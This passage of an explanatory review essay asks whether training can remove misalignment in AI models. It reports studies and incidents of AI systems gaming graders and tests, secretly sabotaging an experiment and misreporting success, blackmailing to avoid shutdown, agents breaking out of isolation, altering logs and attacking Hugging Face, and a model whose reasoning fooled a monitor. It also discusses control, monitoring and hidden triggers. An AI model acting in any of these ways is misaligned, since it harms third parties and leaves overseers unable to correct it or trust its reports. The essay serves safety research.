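| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two results are impressive because the training carried over to situations it had not included. In rare but serious failures, models still made up a principle that permitted scheming, or wrote that they were not supposed to lie and then lied anyway. The improvement in realistic conversations was much smaller. OpenAI says that the two kinds of test are hard to compare because their methods differ, and that it does not fully understand why deception fell by only about half.

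One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial tests. After training, they wrote more often in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they added them. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Ordinary training to improve capabilities also made the models more aware of tests, so later models may be harder to assess.

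In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo calls this the easy case, because his team did nothing to make the models resist the training. The study shows that one training method left a small amount of covert behaviour, but not that more or better training would fail to remove it. It also shows that success would be hard to confirm, because a score of zero could mean that a model had stopped scheming or had learned to hide it better. OpenAI could partly tell these apart by reading the models' reasoning, but this works only while the reasoning stays readable and fairly honest.

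### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

During training, models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in how a task is graded, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model, for example, might write a program that returns the answer a test expects without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

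The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave in ways nobody had trained it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

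Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training based on human preferences. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. This result is more worrying than *Sleeper Agents* in one respect, because the researchers had not planted the deception that survived, although they had made the cheating likely by supplying hints. The result concerns one kind of safety training, and including more programming tasks in it might have worked better.

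A change to the original training worked much better. The researchers told the model in its instructions that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to far less deception and sabotage. Strict warnings against cheating made the other misbehaviour much worse. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to disregard what its developers want when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission.

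Inoculation prompting is only a mitigation, but it addresses the cause, and it prevented most of a problem that later safety training only partly removed. This is good evidence that whether a problem persists can depend on when developers intervene. Anthropic already uses the method in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating the company fails to notice. But Anthropic's *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases, and that developers cannot reliably tell in advance which instruction will work best.

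### A behaviour that later training almost removed

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional scenarios that gave them a motive and an opportunity. Claude 4 models did this despite their safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this training had left a gap because it consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Wei and colleagues had similarly attributed some jailbreaks to gaps in safety training in 2023.

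They tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 further, and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
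| More scenarios of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the training examples were quite unlike the tests. In them, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate was 19%. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

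Training on scenarios close to the test can also give a false sense of success. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Image defences trained only on known attacks had a similar weakness.

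The blackmail behaviour survived one round of safety training and nearly disappeared after another. Researchers who had seen only the Claude 4 results could have mistaken a gap in the training for a permanent property of such models.

However, other failures soon turned up. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four new kinds in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company asks a model to run an experiment that the model has already objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for the experiment with zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported that it had completed successfully. The model admitted this only after the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. Ten other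 models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates do not rank the models fairly. The study shows that a model can do well on the blackmail tests and still be misaligned in other ways. The researchers did not train any model against the behaviour, so the study does not show whether training could remove these other kinds of misalignment too.

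### The break-in at Hugging Face

The failures in these experiments harmed nobody outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of characters. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (METR, 2026).

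Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent concluded it could not solve its task legitimately and set up the board on 8 July. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and found a general way to work out the secret strings without doing the tasks. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked and tell the rest. Others tried to alter the logs of their actions.

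The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, the motive they gave most often was learning how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent produced most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

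The investigators have good evidence about what the agents did, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But almost all of that evidence covers a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about its safeguards. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Training had evidently not removed that behaviour by July, but the investigation does not show whether OpenAI had noticed it earlier or tried to train against it. So although the incident is strong evidence that developers had not removed a serious form of misalignment, it is only weak evidence that they were unable to remove it.

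Anthropic tested its own models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and the results offer a clue to the cause. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This fits the agents' focus on the scorer, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI's models had learned to misbehave in the same way.

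### Cheating that spreads between agents

The message board let one agent's cheat reach hundreds of others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much difference such contact makes, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In most experiments the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, which behaved very differently depending on what it could see:

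| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that agents took acceptance of a cheat as permission, but that they also learned a working method from rejected cheats. Warnings from an honest agent helped mainly when they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In that case 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record showed an acceptance. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

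Vaid did not retrain any of the models, so the experiments do not test whether training could remove the behaviour. The effect was also weaker outside its original setting. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. The cheating spread through content in the agents' shared record, which an operator can control. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

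The results also make earlier tests less reassuring, because developers usually test one model at a time, and a model that rarely cheats alone may still cheat in a team. Not every model does, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models are not reliably better than another's. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so real teams of agents may not encounter accepted cheats as often.

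### Anthropic's review of its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems or accounts. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

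The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures: Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When the researchers strengthened the evidence that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the earlier conversation were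 much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless.

A less capable monitor might have made the same mistake. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. This complicates OpenAI's hope that readable reasoning will reveal misalignment, since reasoning can also hide it, even when the model isn't trying to deceive the monitor.

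Anthropic then had an automated tester put its models in similar but simulated situations:

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave its restricted environment in other work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The newer models improved a great deal, but the first row still shows harmful actions in almost a third of runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the newer models would cause harm in real use, because the tester actively tried to provoke them and both acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. Awareness of a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic reported that a model in the 2025 blackmail study misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, but in the hacking exercises, the belief that nothing was real seemed to make harmful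 actions more likely.

The training of Mythos 5 is the case most relevant to permanence. Anthropic trained one version on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. It trained another version without these tasks. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy.

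Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a mid-training copy of Mythos 5 further on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. This is one comparison on simulated cases, and the researchers could not find a single root cause. Even so, the result suggests that some of the behaviour survived because Anthropic had decided that the training that reduces it was not worth the apparent loss of usefulness.

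Anthropic believes current training methods can probably deal with the particular failures it found. It does not have the same confidence about much more powerful models, and calls making them robustly aligned an unsolved problem.

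## Does the history of attacks carry over to misalignment?

Because few experiments have tested whether training can remove misalignment, people who expect it to persist can point to the much longer record of attacks. Their argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Training made adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections succeed less often, but attackers could still find inputs that worked.
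2. All of these attacks exploit behaviour that a model learned from examples and that nobody can edit line by line.
3. Misalignment is also a flaw in learned behaviour.
4. Training will therefore probably make misalignment rarer without removing it.
5. Developers should therefore plan for the misalignment that remains.

An analogy like this can at most make its conclusion likely. Even if the analogy fails, developers might have good reason to plan for misalignment just because they cannot show that it is gone.

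Researchers have mostly made only parts of this argument. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break most of the image defences, came close to making all of it in a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, which presented the field's failures as a warning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote about worst-case guarantees in 2018 and 2019, argued that one bad failure by a powerful model could do irreversible damage, so developers have to rule out unacceptable behaviour even on very rare inputs. But he treated this as a research problem that might be solved. His goal was also less demanding than that of the image researchers, because it allows a model any number of mistakes on strange inputs as long as none is catastrophic.

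Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, relies less on precedent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones, because he thinks the hardest problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, have yet to arrive. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) combines the two views. It reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes, and lists adversarial robustness among the unsolved problems.

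### Who searches for the failure

The argument from attacks to misalignment has a serious weakness, because nearly all the evidence that flaws persist comes from people or programs that went looking for them. Undefended image classifiers label about 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while a good attack can bring their accuracy close to zero. If nobody is searching for inputs that bring out misalignment, the more relevant precedent is performance on ordinary inputs, where training has a very good record.

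Misaligned behaviour may appear without an attacker searching for an input that triggers it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any hostile prompt. But a failure that appears during ordinary tasks is easier to notice and train against than one hidden among an enormous number of possible inputs. Further training nearly eliminated Claude's misbehaviour in tests of blackmail and sabotage, a better result than any jailbreak defence has achieved against adaptive attacks.

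A search for weaknesses can also happen without an attacker. Reinforcement learning tends to find holes in the grading, as reward hacking shows, and an agent that tries hundreds of routes to a goal may come across one that its developers forgot to close. These weaknesses are in the grading or the agent's environment, whereas a jailbreaker looks for an input that makes the model itself fail. The history of attacks is therefore a good reason to distrust graders and test environments, but a weaker reason to think that a model's aims will stay bad after training.

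In the most worrying case, the model itself recognises the rare situation in which to misbehave. Alignment researchers sometimes illustrate this with a model that behaves well unless its prompt contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester can calculate them, so no test will trigger the misbehaviour and adversarial training cannot include the trigger. A more realistic trigger would be evidence of real use that testers cannot fake convincingly. The planted cues in *Sleeper Agents* worked somewhat like this, but no model is known to have developed such a rule on its own.

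### One failure in a million

Even if training made misalignment very rare, the remaining risk would depend on how often the model acts and what one failure could do. Suppose that a model fails independently with probability p each time someone uses it. Over n uses:

```
chance of at least one failure  =  1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
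|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude or useless answer. But if a single failure could wipe a hospital's records, an operator planning ten million actions would need a rate of about one in a billion to keep the chance of any failure below 1%.

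Such rates are hard to test for. A developer who sees no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. The tests also have to resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative, and are easy to recognise as tests.

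Their alternative is to take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one, and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI, where they work, now uses this method before releases. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the estimated rate of a behaviour was typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later seen in use, but that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, such as a failure that occurs once in a million messages.

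An average can also conceal a high rate in one setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate several rates for its models' break-ins, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds one from a test run by the UK AI Security Institute:

| What is counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
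| All 481 million transcripts searched | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| The 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| About 141,000 from hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's hacking test, 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Some of the incidents in the last row were less serious than the others, and that test ran with internet access deliberately on and the model's hacking safeguards off. Still, someone deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a hacking task with internet access would learn almost nothing from the figure of one in 120 million.

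The formula also fails if a model misbehaves selectively. Suppose one task in a million offers a real opportunity to cause a disaster. If the model fails at random in one task in a million, a failure will coincide with an opportunity about once in a trillion tasks. But a model that misbehaved only when it had such an opportunity, and took every one, would have the same average failure rate and cause a disaster once in a million tasks. Security engineers have faced this problem before, because attackers also choose when a system fails, so that part of the precedent would carry over if a model ever became selective in this way.

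### Failures that hide from tests

Somebody who jailbreaks a model can show the forbidden answer as proof and may earn a prize or a publication. Researchers learned that most image defences had failed through published attacks with similarly visible results. But a misaligned model might behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, and then no comparable record of failures could build up.

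How much a good test result should reassure a developer depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to pass. Suppose that a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If m is the chance that a misaligned model passes too, then:

```
suspicion after a pass  =  (0.1 × m) / (0.1 × m + 0.9)

m = 0.1:   0.01 / 0.91  =  1.1%
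m = 0.8:   0.08 / 0.98  =  8.2%
```

Passing a test removes most of the suspicion that a model is misaligned if the test usually catches misaligned models, but hardly any if they can usually recognise it. Nobody knows the value of m for current models. In March, METR (2026) warned that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers the effect small. His *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) describes how the company found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. The resulting model was much less aware of them and also much less misaligned. If the awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, one would expect the model to have looked more misaligned.

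The UK institute's hacking test shows how hard such questions are to settle. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during the test to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. But the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved through training or recognised the test.

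Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes a similar view of the whole field. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the companies' alignment tests.

Even a visible incident can be hard to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. People argue about how serious a jailbreak is, but they can usually agree that the safeguard failed.

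Hidden misalignment would make the argument from precedent harder to test, because developers might never discover the failures that would support it. The possibility of hidden misalignment also gives developers a reason, independent of precedent, to plan for it.

### Containing a model that understands its limits

The designs that limit prompt injection still work when the attacker understands them. If a program can send a schedule only to John Doe, an attacker who has read the program still can't make it send the schedule to anyone else. But a capable agent, unlike hidden text in an email, can examine the software around it, notice a bug and change its approach while it works. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, for instance, found a way onto the internet.

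Containment against injection also works best when the model is permitted few actions and people can check the software that enforces those limits. A model that helps develop other models needs much wider access, and may write part of the software meant to restrict it. Leike reports that by January 2026 Claude Code was writing almost all of his team's research code. Containing a narrow email assistant is therefore weak evidence that developers can contain a model that helps develop others. Some researchers plan safeguards for models they assume are misaligned.

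### Why misalignment may be easier to fix

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the comparison with jailbreaks altogether. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, they argue that jailbreaking is a way of controlling a model. A jailbroken chatbot is too obedient, because it does what its user wants against its developer's wishes, and that is nearly the opposite of pursuing its own aims. The same applies to prompt injection.

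They also stress how much power developers have over a model. Developers can read every parameter, replay any situation as often as they like, and change the model directly through training. With misalignment, developers also move second, because a model cannot quickly redesign itself in response to a test. In the attacks on defences, the attacker had that advantage. The model also only has to behave acceptably in the situations that actually arise, rather than resist every possible input.

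Recent results support some of this optimism. Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one model put another in tempting situations while a third judges how the second behaves. Leike reports that, by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned in September 2025 than the Claude 4 models had been in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Simple additions to the training data reduced what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail, to "essentially 0". Earlier in 2025, Leike had been nervous enough about the problem to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

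Belrose and Pope's objection seriously weakens the argument from jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to the image classifiers or KataGo, which don't follow instructions. KataGo misjudged rings of stones because what it had learned didn't carry over to unusual positions, and a model's good behaviour could likewise fail in unusual situations. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to describe as too much obedience, since nobody had asked for it, although the agents were trying to score well on a task that people had set.

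Leike's near-zero figure covers a kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic had trained against. Researchers found other kinds in simulated workplaces later in 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face came six months after the post. Leike also concedes that today's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models do. He calls alignment "an unsolved problem" for models whose work people cannot follow. The plan is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work on this harder problem. One reader objected in a reply to the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas researchers that are all copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

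Misalignment can be called "solvable" and still leave a risk that few industries would be allowed to run. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as writing that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that releases a model has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before any of these disputes are settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how one company did so. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, of which the most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model. The misalignment section considers whether a model might use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research.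 For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic estimates how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and severe, but limited to some situations | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
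| Unknown, severe and present everywhere | It is very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic thus already plans for misalignment that remains after training because it has observed some, which is a better reason than any analogy. The report's judgements about unknown misalignment depend heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If the claim is right, the lack of evidence for severe misalignment is reassuring, but Anthropic lists the possibility that the claim is wrong among the report's limitations.

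Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rated the overall risk "low". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from earlier models "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the new report for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating from "very low".

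In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

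The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and say it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during the company's checks.

The findings neither confirm nor refute the prediction that misalignment will survive training, but they show that experts were unwilling to rely on training as the main reason for calling the risk low. Limited capability also protects only temporarily, because developers are working to make models more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capability, and the models of July 2026 were far more capable than those it covered.

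In November METR reviewed another section of the same report, on the danger that AI might speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
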